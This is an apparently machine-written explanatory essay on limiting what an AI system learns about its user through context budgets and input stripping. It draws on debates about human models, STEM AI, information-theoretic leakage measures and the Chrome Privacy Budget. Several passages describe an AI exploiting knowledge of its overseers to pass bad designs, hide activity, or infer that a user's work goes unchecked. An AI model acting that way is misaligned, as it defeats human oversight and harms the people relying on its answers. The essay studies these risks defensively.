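# Limiting what an AI system can learn about its user in one episode: context budgets and input stripping

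## Why limit what a system learns about its user

A context budget is a fixed limit on how much an AI system may read in one run. Input stripping means removing or rewriting parts of a request before the system reads it. Both restrict what the system can learn about its user. They matter most for domain-restricted systems, which developers build for one technical field, such as mathematics or chip design, and keep away from other subjects. One reason to restrict a system this way is to limit its understanding of people so that it will be bad at deceiving them. But every request a person writes to the system gives it some information about that person.

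Language models read and write text in tokens, units of about four or five characters of English. An episode is one run of a system, which starts from a blank state and keeps nothing for the next run. The model's context is everything it can read during the episode: the request, the operator's standing instructions, any documents and tool results that software fetches, and the model's own earlier output. A single question may be a hundred tokens long. An agent that spends hours in a firm's files can read hundreds of thousands of tokens, many of them in messages people wrote to each other.

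### The argument against human models

A human model is any representation inside an AI system that lets it predict what one or more people will think or do. Many AI safety proposals depend on human models because the system has to learn what people want from their approval or behaviour. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) gave reasons to be wary of this dependence and called for more research on systems that work without human models.

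Their main example is a powerful system that designs a mass transit network for a new city. Its builders are not certain that it is safe, so they first run it on invented city data. The designs seem reasonable and come with metrics and supporting arguments, and the builders must decide whether to go ahead. If the system knows about transit and nothing about its judges, a design that looks good is decent evidence of a design that is good. If it also knows what its judges tend to approve of, it can succeed with a bad design that looks good, and the builders should expect to be fooled to the extent that such a design is easier to compose than a good one. They compare this to a student who studies past tests instead of the material. The builders' approval is then no longer an independent audit of the design. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made the same point in machine-learning terms in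 the Alignment Newsletter: human approval can serve as a test set only if the system has not already optimised for it.

The audit is never fully independent, because builders who reject flawed designs, adjust the system and try again are selecting for designs that get past it. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge this, but consider the selection pressure weaker than optimisation inside the system, which happens far more often.

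Another concern in the post is that a bug could leave a system pursuing the wrong objective, in the extreme case the right one with its sign reversed. The worst outcomes then seem more likely if the objective involves human preferences than if it involves, say, solving puzzles. A system with a good psychological model of its overseers could also manipulate them more easily, by hiding its activity, finding loopholes they will miss, or persuading them. The post lists some more speculative concerns, including that a detailed enough simulation of a person might itself be able to suffer.

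### STEM AI

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, described a similar design and named it STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, which inspect a model's internal computations, to check that it was not reasoning about anything beyond those problems. Such a model might become very good at technical work and still lack most of what it would need to deceive anyone.

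Hubinger acknowledged that a model that considers only what is in its sandbox could still create other models that consider what lies outside. Developers would therefore have to prevent the model from running any optimisation of its own, or limit that optimisation to the immediate step. Hubinger hoped that the absence of human models would make either condition easier to enforce. A system whose safety depends on never modelling humans also cannot help align other AI systems to them. It could therefore speed up the technology for building dangerous AI without improving anyone's ability to make that AI safe.

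The sandbox in this proposal governs what the model trains on and what it thinks about, but doesn't address what the model can learn from the tasks it is given. Kumar and Garrabrant had already noticed that even tasks that seem independent of people reveal a little about the motives behind them. A puzzle, for example, contains information about whoever designed it.

### Weights, records and context

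An AI system's knowledge of people can be in three places. Some of it is in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed from one episode to the next. Some is in stored records, such as user profiles, memory files and logs of old conversations. The rest arrives in the context of the current episode.

A coding assistant today draws on all three. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It places the e-mail address of the user's account in the context, and its memory system accumulates facts about the user in files. They also gave a Claude model a name and professional background for its user, then asked what it knew about that person. For 61 to 71% of the famous people they tried, the model recalled specific public achievements from its weights.

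Context budgets and input stripping act only on the context, so they can limit what a model knows about its user but not what it knows about people in general. A model trained on much of the internet still knows how junior employees behave and how flattery works, whatever a filter removes from a request. A developer who tightly limits the context of a general-purpose model therefore gets much less than Kumar and Garrabrant asked for. If the model was trained only on technical material, the same limits remove its main remaining source of information about people.

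Stored records affect an episode only when software copies part of them into the context. A budget caps the amount copied, but the records can keep growing, and *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) notes that leakage of personal attributes can build up over repeated interactions. If an operator trains the next model on logged requests, some of what users wrote also ends up in the weights, which a context budget does not limit.

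The information in the three places also doesn't add up in a simple way. A film star's name takes up two or three tokens and gives the model access to everything in its weights about that person, while an unknown engineer's name gives it almost nothing. But the phrase "new to the job" is also short, and it lets the model apply to the engineer everything in its weights about people who are new to their jobs.

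### The model as the observer

Context budgets and input stripping are meant to limit what the model itself can learn about the user. Work on privacy, by contrast, usually guards against an outsider who obtains the data, or against the company that runs the service and keeps the logs.

Encrypting the message on its way to the provider doesn't limit what the model learns, since the model has to read plain text to answer. A program between the user and the model can replace the user's name with a placeholder and put the name back into the answer, even if the provider knows exactly who is asking.

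Treating the model itself as a possible threat also changes which information needs protecting. An outsider attempting fraud or blackmail generally has to identify the individual. A model steering someone towards a bad answer would need to predict that person's reactions, and a surname would help it less than a hint that the person is inexperienced or on a tight deadline. Models do respond to such hints. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, report that outputs often shift with demographic cues even when users never state who they are.

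The system that could learn about the user is also the one doing the work, so it must receive whatever the task requires. Ordinary privacy engineering can often avoid this difficulty.

### One engineer's request

Consider an invented message from a structural engineer who wants a model to check how much bending a steel beam can take before it buckles sideways:

> Morning, sorry to bother you again. I'm the only engineer in our Leeds office this week, my boss is on maternity leave. Beam over the new entrance of a primary school: 457 x 191 x 82 UB, S355, 9.2 m span, restrained at midspan. I make the buckling resistance 370 kNm. Does that look right? Client wants it Friday, bit nervous tbh.

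The message is about sixty words long, and fewer than half of them concern the beam. The rest show that the writer is in a small office in Leeds, with a school project, a deadline and an absent boss. None of these details names anybody, but together they might well single out one firm, which makes them what privacy researchers call quasi-identifiers. Someone who knew the local trade could perhaps find the name with a phone call or two.

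The message's wording gives more clues about the user. "Tbh" and the clipped "bit nervous" suggest an informal writer, probably not near retirement. The opening apology suggests deference, and "again" shows that there were earlier requests, even if the model can't see them. A paraphrase could remove these clues while keeping every fact about the beam.

Depending on the software, the context might also include metadata that the engineer did not type and may never see, such as an account e-mail address, the date and time, the name of the working folder, or the author field of an attached drawing. An e-mail address can identify the engineer even if the message has been carefully edited to remove identifying details.

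Even if a filter deletes everything else, the problem itself still gives clues about the user. "457 x 191 x 82 UB" is a designation from the British range of steel beams, and S355 is a European steel grade, so the system can still infer the user's likely country. The level of the question also suggests how experienced the user is, because an engineer with twenty years' practice would seldom ask for reassurance about a routine calculation. Input stripping can do little to remove these clues, because changing the problem would change the answer.

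For safety, the most sensitive item here is arguably the news that nobody else in the office will check the result, rather than the city or the firm. The engineer is the auditor in Kumar and Garrabrant's sense, and a model can infer from one remark about maternity leave that the audit will be weak. The model doesn't need that remark to do the buckling calculation.

### Does a useful system need to know people?

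Shah agreed with much of the reasoning in *Thoughts on Human Models* but rejected its main thrust, in a long comment under the post and more briefly in the Alignment Newsletter. Shah argued that people want very specific behaviour from AI systems. If each bit of information about what people want halves the space of possible behaviours, it takes a great many bits to reach behaviour that anyone would call useful. A system that has taken in all those bits and interpreted them correctly has a human model, perhaps an implicit one. If developers forbid such models, their systems will be less useful and other people will use other techniques. Shah saw two ways around this. A single developer might be far enough ahead to accept worse performance, which Shah thought particularly unlikely. Very strong global coordination might also work, but Shah had no strong view on its prospects and guessed only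 that other people were pessimistic.

This is a serious objection to keeping a system ignorant of people in general, but a weaker one to limiting its context. What people generally expect of a beam check, such as correct units and a conservative answer, can stay in the weights or the operator's instructions, where no budget removes it. The task requires very little information about this particular engineer. Writing a tactful letter to the client would require more, so the objection is stronger in that case.

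Shah accepts a gradient of this kind. In *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*, a conversation published by Bensinger (2021), Shah favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. Shah cited AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, as proof that some excellent science needs no model of humans. But Shah would bet that a system can't be trained to reason well about science in general unless it learns how to reason from humans.

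### Does ignorance cost oversight?

Most of that conversation, held in February 2021, concerned a different objection, that avoiding human models means giving up much of people's oversight of how a system reasons. Developers can reward a system for its results alone, or they can also have people judge the process that produced them. Judging the process might make a system much safer, because people can correct bad reasoning before it does damage. But the judgements contain a lot of information about the judges, which the system will learn. Shah had not appreciated this link between process feedback and human models before the conversation, and guessed, with a number made up on the spot, that such feedback might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten but make little difference in a marketing system.

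Garrabrant answered that with twenty years of effort, overseers might learn to distinguish a model thinking about physics from one thinking about people, but saw no hope of distinguishing a model that thinks about people for legitimate reasons from one that is working out how to manipulate them. Banning all thinking about people at least gives overseers a boundary they can monitor. Garrabrant argued that this route's risks were different in kind and that researchers should keep both it and the human feedback route open, but did not claim it was safer. Shah, who was more optimistic about oversight, thought the human feedback route was over 100 times more likely to work.

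Limits on the context avoid part of this dilemma. Developers give process feedback during training, where it affects the weights, so they can use as much of it as seems wise and still keep the engineer's circumstances out of the episode. Overseers can also read a model's reasoning without adding anything to its context. The conflict returns when the user is the overseer. An engineer who queries a step, objects to the reply and explains why is doing what a careful auditor should, but the model can learn more from each message about how the engineer thinks.

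Shah also raised a difficulty about systems far more capable than people. A STEM system with its own goals might seek resources, which would give it a reason to learn about the humans who control those resources, and it could learn fast. A context budget helps only if the system has no other way to get the information. With open web access, it could look up the Leeds office.

The two sides also disagreed about whether it is useful to limit a system's knowledge of humans only partly. Kumar and Garrabrant wrote that developers should model humans very well or not at all, and should decide which early. Shah preferred to think of human modeling on a scale from 0 to 10, where a system's place depends mainly on its task. Context budgets and input stripping make sense only on something like Shah's view, because they reduce what a model knows about its user but almost never eliminate it.

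## Counting in bits what an episode can reveal

A context budget needs a unit for the information it limits. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, measures information in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a question with two equally likely answers. In the formulas below, U stands for whatever an observer might want to know about the user, such as a name or level of experience, and C stands for the context of one episode.

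### Four measures

Suppose a firm has eight engineers: four in London, two in Manchester and two in Leeds. A model receives a request that each engineer is equally likely to have sent. The request mentions the sender's office and contains no other clue to who sent it.

The surprisal of a fact is minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability. A request comes from Leeds with probability 1/4, so the word "Leeds" carries 2 bits. It halves the list of eight possible senders twice, leaving two. "London" has probability 1/2 and carries 1 bit.

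Entropy is the average surprisal over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability: H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). It measures an observer's uncertainty before seeing the outcome. The sender's identity has an entropy of 3 bits because the sender is equally likely to be any of eight people. The office has an entropy of ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits.

Mutual information is the average amount by which seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another: I(U;C) = H(U) − H(U|C), where H(U|C) is the average uncertainty about the user that remains after an observer reads the context. Half of the firm's requests leave four candidates (2 bits) and half leave two (1 bit). On average, 1.5 of the original 3 bits remain, so the mutual information is 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 bits.

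Min-entropy leakage measures how much the data helps an observer who gets a single guess. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues define it in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* as the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of guessing right after seeing the data and the chance before. An observer who hasn't seen the request guesses the sender correctly one time in eight. Seeing it raises the chance to one in four for London and one in two for the other offices, or 3/8 on average. A correct guess is then three times as likely, so the leakage is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

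### The 33-bit figure

To single out one person among 8 billion, an observer needs log₂(8,000,000,000) bits, or about 33. A primer by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, shows how quickly ordinary facts add up to that many bits. A star sign carries 3.58 bits, a birthday carries 8.51, and a postcode in Louisville, Kentucky, that had 452 residents carries 23.81. The birthday and postcode together carry 32.32 bits, just short of the 32.6 needed for the world population at the time. The person's gender adds one more bit, which brings the total above that threshold.

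Bits can be added this way only when the facts are independent. Someone who already knows a person's birthday learns nothing from their star sign. If they know only that the birthday is in December, learning that the sign is Capricorn gives them 1.63 bits, less than half of what it would give them if they knew nothing about the birthday.

One weakness of the 33-bit threshold is that it applies only to an observer who starts from the whole of humanity, and few observers do. If a chip-design tool has 5,000 licensed users, 12.3 bits are enough to pick one out.

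It also assumes that people are spread evenly over the possible descriptions. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) models how often a matching technique finds the right person as the population grows. With 40 bits of entropy, well above 33, the technique can correctly identify anywhere from 45% to 99% of the world's people, depending on how unevenly they fall into groups that share the same details. An average well above 33 bits may therefore still leave someone with common details hidden, while someone with rare details stands out even when the average is well below 33.

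*33 Bits of Nonsense*, published in 2011 by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, raised a different objection. It pointed out that recognising someone as the same person as before doesn't reveal their name, and that an observer needs a second source linking the details to identities to get it. This is a fair point about advertisers and leaked databases, but it is less reassuring about a language model, which may have such a source in its weights or on the web.

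### The ceiling that length sets

Mutual information is symmetric, so I(U;C) also equals H(C) − H(C|U). H(C|U) is the uncertainty about the context that would remain if you already knew everything U covers about the user. It can't be negative, so the context can't carry more information about the user than H(C), the total information it carries.

The total has a limit too. With a vocabulary of V tokens there are V^T different texts of T tokens. Entropy is greatest when all of them are equally likely, and it is then log₂(V^T), or T × log₂(V). Putting the two steps together gives the ceiling:

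I(U;C) ≤ H(C) ≤ T × log₂(V)

OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens, so each token can carry at most 16.6 bits. A context of a thousand tokens can therefore carry up to about 16,600 bits, roughly 500 times the 33 or so bits needed to single out one person on Earth. Even two tokens can carry up to 33.2 bits, so a developer relying on the cap alone to guarantee that no user could be singled out would have to limit the context to one token.

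Only text that varies from user to user counts towards T. An operator's standing instructions may run to thousands of tokens, but if they are the same in every episode, they reveal nothing about who is asking.

### How many bits English carries

Real messages carry far less information than the ceiling, because most strings of tokens are gibberish and even sensible text is largely predictable. Shannon estimated the entropy of English in 1951 by asking people to guess a text letter by letter. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, repeated this with language models instead of people. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which directly gives the surprisal of the token that actually follows. The average surprisal over many texts is an upper bound on the entropy of the language, because a model that predicted the text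 better would have a lower average.

They ran four open models on web pages, encyclopedia articles, news and poetry. With about 100 characters of preceding text, their entropy estimates for web pages fell within Shannon's bounds. Shannon thought the curve flattened out at about that point, but theirs was still falling at 10,000 characters. Because they found no plateau, they infer that the remaining entropy must be under half a bit per character once a reader knows what sort of text it is. Poems were harder to predict, and their curve seemed to level off.

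Other recent estimates are close to this range. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) estimates an average of 2.56 nats (3.7 bits) per token, consistent with Shannon's figure of about 1 bit per character. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026), using a method that needs no language model, estimates 0.77 bits per character for long-form prose from Project Gutenberg with digits and punctuation removed.

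A message of 125 words has about 700 characters, counting spaces. At 0.5 to 1 bit per character, it carries 350 to 700 bits, well below the token ceiling of about 2,400 bits. The upper end is more realistic for a short request, because the reader has little preceding text to predict from, and beam sizes and slang are harder to guess than the text of a novel.

At these rates, 33 bits fill 33 to 66 characters, or about six to twelve words. A length cap alone therefore rules out identification only if it limits requests to a few words, which is too short for nearly any technical question. If requests are longer, the share of their bits that concerns the user has to fall. The 33 bits are 5 to 9% of the 125-word message and about 1% of a thousand tokens of ordinary prose.

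Some of that share is in the writing style. *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (2025) reports training a separate small model on each of eight authors. Each model predicted unseen text by its own author better than the other models did, well enough to attribute every author's text correctly. When training on an author lets a model predict that author's text using fewer bits, the bits saved are information the text carries about the author. A hypothetical saving of 0.02 bits per character would come to 14 bits over 700 characters. The experiment could demonstrate at most 3 bits, because it had only eight authors to choose from.

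The estimates for English are averages over ordinary text, and a particular user's text can exceed them. For example, a nine-digit passport number carries up to 30 bits. The ceiling of 16.6 bits per token is much looser, but it holds whatever the user types.

### What later steps can add

If a program computes Z from the context C and has no other access to the user, then I(U;Z) ≤ I(U;C) by the data-processing inequality. Z could be a stripped version of the request, a summary, or the model's own reasoning about it. Z cannot contain more information about the user than C does, however long the model reasons. If software fetches documents from a fixed library based only on the request, those documents add no information about the user either.

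The condition about other access matters a great deal in practice, because a stored profile, a web search for the user's firm, and a clock showing that the request arrived at three in the morning each violate it.

The inequality also describes an ideal observer who extracts everything the text contains, and real models extract less. A more capable model, or the same model with more time to reason, may infer things from an old message that an earlier one missed. Developers who measure what today's model can infer would have to repeat the measurement for the next one. A limit on what the text contains would still hold for the new model.

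The limit holds even when the input contains a film star's name, which links the user to many facts stored in the model's weights. Those facts were there before the episode, and the name adds only the information that this user is that star. Alvim and colleagues proved a general result that covers such cases. Data that leak information about one secret may also leak information about other secrets correlated with it, but the leakage about those never exceeds the capacity of the original channel, meaning the most that channel could leak under any starting beliefs. A two-token name can therefore leak at most 33 bits about the user's marriages.

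### Several messages

For two messages from one user, the chain rule gives I(U;C₁,C₂) = I(U;C₁) + I(U;C₂|C₁). The last term is the information the second message adds for an observer who has read the first. It can be smaller than what the second message would reveal alone, as with the star sign after the birthday, or far larger. For example, an engineer might mention in one episode that they share a birthday with their boss, and give the boss's birthday in another. Neither message alone makes any date more likely to be the engineer's birthday, but together they reveal all 8.51 bits of it.

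Two leaks that are each close to zero can therefore add up to a large one. Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas (2026), in *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy*, dealt with this problem in a system that answers questions using a model trained on private data. It adds random noise to its answers so that their mutual information with the training data stays within a budget. The budget limits every possible attack, through an inequality in which q is an attacker's best chance of success without the answers and p the chance with them:

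p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ I

With a budget of 0.36 bits, for instance, an attacker guessing whether a given record was in the training data, at even odds, can be right at most 83.78% of the time. But if the system set the noise for each answer separately, the total leak would have no useful limit, because a questioner could choose each query to exploit the previous answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore made the system recalculate its noise after every answer to account for what earlier answers had disclosed, which let them prove that the budgets add up. After a million answers on one image dataset, an attacker's success rate was still at most 51.08%.

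Hard limits on message size add up across episodes. Whatever an observer has read before, a new message of T tokens from a vocabulary of size V can't add more than T × log₂(V) bits. So if a fixed form limits every episode to 10 bits, three linked episodes reveal at most 30. But if 10 bits is only a developer's estimate of what each episode reveals about the user on its own, three together might reveal more than 30.

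### What an attack proves

Developers can seldom calculate how much a real message reveals, because nobody knows the probability of every possible message from every possible person. They can instead test an attack that tries to identify users from their messages. A perfect observer would succeed at least as often, so the attack's success rate gives a lower bound on the leakage.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, removed names and other direct identifiers from posting histories on the forum Hacker News, then used language models to match LinkedIn profiles to those histories. Among about 89,000 candidates, the attack found the right account for 55.2% of the profiles at a setting where 90% of its answers were correct. Every profile had a true match in the pool, so a blind guess would have succeeded about one time in 89,000. The attack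 was 0.552 × 89,000, or about 49,000, times as likely to succeed as a blind guess, so the min-entropy leakage is at least log₂(49,000), or about 15.6 bits.

The number of candidates limits how many bits the test can show. With the same posts but only 1,000 candidates, the method succeeded 68.3% of the time, which shows only 9.4 bits. Even a perfect score among 89,000 candidates would have shown at most 16.4 bits. The figure also describes whole posting histories by people who had linked the two accounts themselves, and Lermen and colleagues expect such people to be easier to match than most. One request to a technical assistant would normally contain much less information.

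The bound also depends on the measure. With p = 0.552 and q = 1/89,000, the inequality from the previous section gives a mutual information of at least 8.1 bits. That is about half of 15.6 bits because mutual information averages over all users, including the many whom the attack failed to find.

A failed attack proves much less. *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023) notes that someone may later devise a better attack, which would show that the earlier tests had underestimated the leak. In the study by Lermen and colleagues, for example, an older matching method, adapted from a well-known attack on Netflix ratings, found only 0.1% of the same profiles at the same precision. Anyone who had tested the forum posts with that method alone could have concluded that they were nearly anonymous.

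Collecting more data doesn't fully solve this. Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2019), in *F-BLEAU*, studied programs that estimate leakage from a system's inputs and outputs. Several of these estimators converge on the true value as examples accumulate, but no estimator can guarantee its accuracy from a finite number of examples. The simplest kind counts how often each output occurs with each secret, so it is no use for outputs missing from its examples. Two users rarely send exactly the same paragraph, so simple counting doesn't work for free text.

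Estimators built on neural networks can miss a leak completely. *Separating Measurement Failures from Defence Failures in Split Language-Model Privacy* (Politis and Pappas, 2026) gives a minimal example. A popular method trains a network to distinguish true pairs of secret and output from shuffled ones, then uses the network's scores to compute a lower bound on mutual information. If the network has learned nothing and gives every pair a score of zero, the estimate is 0 bits, even when the output is an exact copy of an 8-bit secret.

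Politis and Pappas also re-examined earlier experiments on split learning, in which a user's device runs part of a neural network and a server runs the rest. In one experiment, an indexing error caused the researchers to score their attack on the word after the one it was supposed to recover, so the result could not show that the text was protected. In another, only four of the 24 required attacks had passed the checks that they worked, but those four were enough to prove leaks in 13 of the 19 designs. A working attack that succeeds is good evidence of a leak even if every other test was broken, but a claim of safety needs an upper bound on how much can leak. That bound has to come from the system's design, for example from added noise or the number of different messages it can accept.

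### Why averages mislead

Mutual information and entropy are averages over users, so a low value can hide the complete identification of a few people. *Entropy and Privacy Analysis*, a post by the web engineer Martin Thomson on the blog Low Entropy, describes a system that sorts 100 people into two groups and labels each person by group. If each group has 50 people, the label reveals 1 bit about everyone. If one group has 99 people and the other has one, the label reveals 0.0145 bits about each of the 99 and 6.64 bits about the person in the other group, which identifies that person completely. The average is 0.08 bits, so judged by the average, the uneven split looks more than ten times better for privacy than the even one.

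Similarly, on a larger scale, a system that fully identified one user in 33 at random, and revealed nothing about the others, would leak about 1 bit on average, since each identification takes 33 bits. The inequality of Zhu and colleagues shows that, with 1 bit of mutual information, an observer could name at most 3.7% of 8 billion people, which is close to one in 33. For a service with a million users, 3.7% would be 37,000 people.

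Averages can even rank two systems in the wrong order. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) repeats an example by the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith, in which two programs handle a random 64-bit secret. The first discloses the whole secret one time in eight and otherwise almost nothing. The second always discloses the first 9 bits. The mutual information is 8.17 bits for the first program and 9 bits for the second, so the second looks worse, even though an observer of it still has to guess the remaining 55 bits.

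Issa, Wagner and Kamath proposed a stricter measure, maximal leakage. It is the logarithm of the largest factor by which the data can improve a guess about anything that depends on the user. The developer can calculate it without knowing what the observer wants to learn or how common each kind of user is. If the number of possible texts is finite, the developer finds, for each text, the highest probability with which any user would send it, then adds these probabilities and takes the logarithm. In the firm with three offices, each office name has a user who is certain to send it, so the sum is 3 and the maximal leakage is log₂ 3. Averaged over requests, a guess about the sender's age, mood or salary becomes at most three times as likely to be right. Issa and colleagues show that this limit doesn't change if the observer makes several guesses, settles for an approximate answer, or chooses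 what to guess only after reading the request.

| Measure | What it describes | Firm with three offices | Groups of 99 and one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | Average fall in uncertainty | 1.5 bits | 0.08 bits |
| Min-entropy leakage | Improvement in a single guess at the person | 1.58 bits | 1 bit |
| Maximal leakage | Largest improvement in a guess about anything | 1.58 bits | 1 bit |
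| Highest surprisal | Loss to the most exposed person | 2 bits | 6.64 bits |

Maximal leakage is never smaller than mutual information, and it obeys the data-processing inequality. The ceiling of T × log₂(V) also applies to it, but the lower figures for the entropy of English do not, because maximal leakage depends on which texts are possible, not on how rare they are. A developer who budgets 1 bit per character limits the average leak but has no guarantee about unusual messages.

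Even maximal leakage averages over the texts that might arrive, so it is only 1 bit for the groups of 99 and one. A developer has to look at individual surprisals to find the person who is alone in a group. Low Entropy recommends examining the whole distribution of surprisals, including the high percentiles, and considering the worst case separately.

### Identity and traits

All these measures depend on what U stands for. If it stands only for identity, they can miss information that a manipulative model could use. A colleague may know who the Leeds engineer is without knowing that the engineer is nervous this week. Mood, tiredness and deadlines each add very few bits to the 33 that identify a person.

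Suppose one request in twenty comes from an engineer whose work nobody else will check. A remark that reveals this has a surprisal of 4.3 bits. It leaves 250 possible senders among the chip-design tool's 5,000 users, so it does fairly little to identify the engineer. But it raises the model's estimate of the probability that a bad answer will go unchecked from 5% to near certainty. A budget of 10 bits would leave any user as one of roughly 8 million possible people in the world, but it is enough to reveal the answers to ten yes-or-no questions about that user's character and circumstances.

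Alvim and colleagues provide some of the tools for counting this kind of harm. In their g-leakage framework, the analyst specifies how much an observer gains from each guess for each possible value of the secret. The analyst can reward guesses that are close or that get a single property of the secret right, and can penalize wrong guesses. For manipulation, the analyst might reward a correct prediction of whether the user will check the answer. Whatever gains the analyst chooses, g-leakage cannot exceed the maximum min-entropy leakage over all starting beliefs.

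That limit is still a ratio, and ratios are a poor guide to whether a trait has been revealed. Alvim and colleagues consider a database of 1,000 users' passwords, each 10 bits long, and a program that discloses one of them at random. The disclosure multiplies an observer's chance of guessing the entire database by 1,024, but that chance remains negligible. It also multiplies the chance of guessing at least one user's password by 1,024, from about one in a thousand to certainty. Both increases count as 10 bits, so Alvim and colleagues also study the difference between the chances before and after a disclosure.

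For common traits, the difference is clearly more informative. If half of a tool's users are beginners, and a request raises the model's confidence that this user is a beginner from 50% to 95%, the guess has improved by less than 1 bit. No practical length cap can prevent a leak that small, since a single word such as "newbie" can cause it.

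## A budget in bits that was proposed for web browsers

In 2019, Google announced a plan for a limit of this kind in its Chrome browser, called the Privacy Budget. Chrome would have estimated how many bits each property of a browser reveals about its user, added them up for each website, and stopped the site from reading more once it reached a limit. No browser implemented the plan, and Google has dropped it. Critics at Mozilla and Brave, which make rival browsers, analyzed it in detail, and several of their objections also apply to a context budget.

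### Browser fingerprinting

Websites traditionally recognise returning visitors with cookies, small files that the browser stores and sends back. When browsers began to block cookies, some trackers turned to fingerprinting, which recognises a browser by a combination of properties such as its version, screen size, language and installed fonts. Few people share the whole combination, even though many share each property. A user can delete a cookie, but can't easily change a fingerprint or even tell that a site has taken one.

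One of these properties is the user-agent string, a line of text that names the browser and operating system in every page request. The EFF analysed 36 hours of requests to its website in September 2009 and found that the string carried about 10.5 bits on average, so only one browser in about 1,500 would share it. The most common string, from Firefox on Windows XP, carried 5 bits at most, while strings from BlackBerry phones averaged about 15.

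*How Unique Is Your Web Browser?* (Eckersley, 2010) reported on fuller fingerprints from 470,161 browsers that had visited an EFF test site. The fingerprints carried at least 18.1 bits, and 83.6% were unique in the sample. However, visitors to a privacy test are not typical users. *Technical Comments on Privacy Budget* (Rescorla, 2021), Mozilla's main critique of the plan, cites a 2018 study of over 2 million users in which only 33.6% had unique fingerprints.

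Changes in fingerprints gave people little protection. Of 8,833 visitors who came back to the test site after more than a day, 37.4% had a different fingerprint. When Eckersley had a simple program guess which old fingerprint each new one had come from, 99.1% of its guesses were right.

### How the budget would have worked

Google's explainer, *Privacy Budget*, set out the plan in stages. Chrome would first collect statistics from users' browsers to estimate how much each property reveals. It would then total what each site reads, from a user's first visit until the user clears the site's data, without blocking anything. The totals would help Google choose a limit that didn't break large parts of the web, and Google could contact the sites above that limit before Chrome began enforcing it.

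Every site receives some properties, such as the user-agent string and the IP address, whether or not it requests them. A browser can't detect whether a site uses them, so it would have to count them against every site's budget.

Suppose the limit is 20 bits. A page request reveals 10.5 bits through the user-agent string and 4.9 bits (Rescorla's figure) through the user's preferred language, so the site has used 15.4 bits before it requests any information. Its own code then reads the screen size to arrange the page. Counted as 4 bits, an invented figure, this brings the total to 19.4. An advertising script on the same page then requests the graphics card model, counted as 3 bits, also an invented figure. That would bring the total to 22.4, so the browser refuses the request.

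The refusal could be an error message, an imprecise value, or the same generic answer for everyone. Chrome might instead stop the page from storing or sending anything once the page reached the limit. Rescorla doubted that adding random noise to the answers would work. If the noise differed each time, a site could ask repeatedly and average it out, and if it stayed the same, the noisy value would itself help identify the browser.

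Google argued that the budget would limit tracking without taking useful features away from every site. *Covert Tracking*, a page from the Chromium Projects, the open-source project behind Chrome, called it the "overarching strategy" against fingerprinting. Each developer would choose what to use the bits for. Google expected many developers to have better uses for them than learning the operating system, so it planned to stop sending such details automatically and let sites request the ones they needed. It also accepted that 3D games and video calls might never fit within a reasonable budget. For these, the browser would ask the user's permission and warn that the site might then be able to identify them.

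### The price of a property

Rescorla considered two ways to decide how many bits to deduct when a site reads a property, and found neither satisfactory. The browser could always deduct the property's entropy, which is the average number of bits it reveals across all users. This deducts too much for common values and too little for rare ones. In the EFF's sample, the user-agent string's average of 10.5 bits is more than double what the most common string reveals, and over 4 bits less than what a typical BlackBerry's reveals. Alternatively, the browser could deduct the surprisal of the actual value, meaning the number of bits that value reveals, but it would then need a constantly updated table of how common every value is. People with unusual settings would also use up a site's budget faster, so a page that worked for most visitors could fail for them.

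The number of bits assigned to a browser attribute also depends on whose browsers are in the sample. Rescorla lists 9.8 bits for the user-agent string. Gretenkort (2021), in *The Feasibility of Limiting Access to Fingerprintable Surfaces in Web Browsers*, lists 7.15, and both cite the same 2018 study. *How Unique is Whose Web Browser?* (2024) recalculated entropies for different proportions of men and women. User-agent strings were more varied among the women in its data, and details of graphics hardware tended to be more distinctive among the men.

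Estimating how much a site learns from several properties together is harder still, because many properties are correlated. Mozilla's *Analysis of Google’s Privacy Budget Proposal* gives the example of screen width and height, where a site that knows one learns little from the other. The 20-bit example above ignores such overlaps. It counts the user's language twice, because user-agent strings in 2009 included the language.

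Such errors matter because the budget can't be large. With about 2³² internet users, a 24-bit fingerprint leaves groups of 2⁸, or 256, people who look alike, if users are spread evenly. Rescorla thought groups could hardly be smaller than that, so 24 bits was roughly the highest limit possible. But the entropies Rescorla lists for the parts of an ordinary Firefox page request add up to about 24.5 bits, not counting the separate entry for the platform, which the user-agent string already includes. By this simple addition, a site would exceed the limit before its page had run any code.

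Calculating the total correctly requires the joint distribution, which is how often each combination of values occurs. Rescorla judged the table of these frequencies too large to send to every browser and noted that it might contain sensitive information. The browser maker would also have to fingerprint its own users to compile it.

Google researchers later did some of this measurement. In *Assessing Web Fingerprinting Risk*, Bacis, Bilogrevic and colleagues (2024) used reports from tens of millions of Chrome browsers and accounted for correlations. They warned that earlier work might have grossly overestimated the risk by neglecting correlations, and confirmed that entropy is a useful stand-in for risk. A company with Chrome's reach can evidently measure average risk well, but a working budget also has to calculate how much each new read reveals, given everything the site has already read.

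### When the budget runs out

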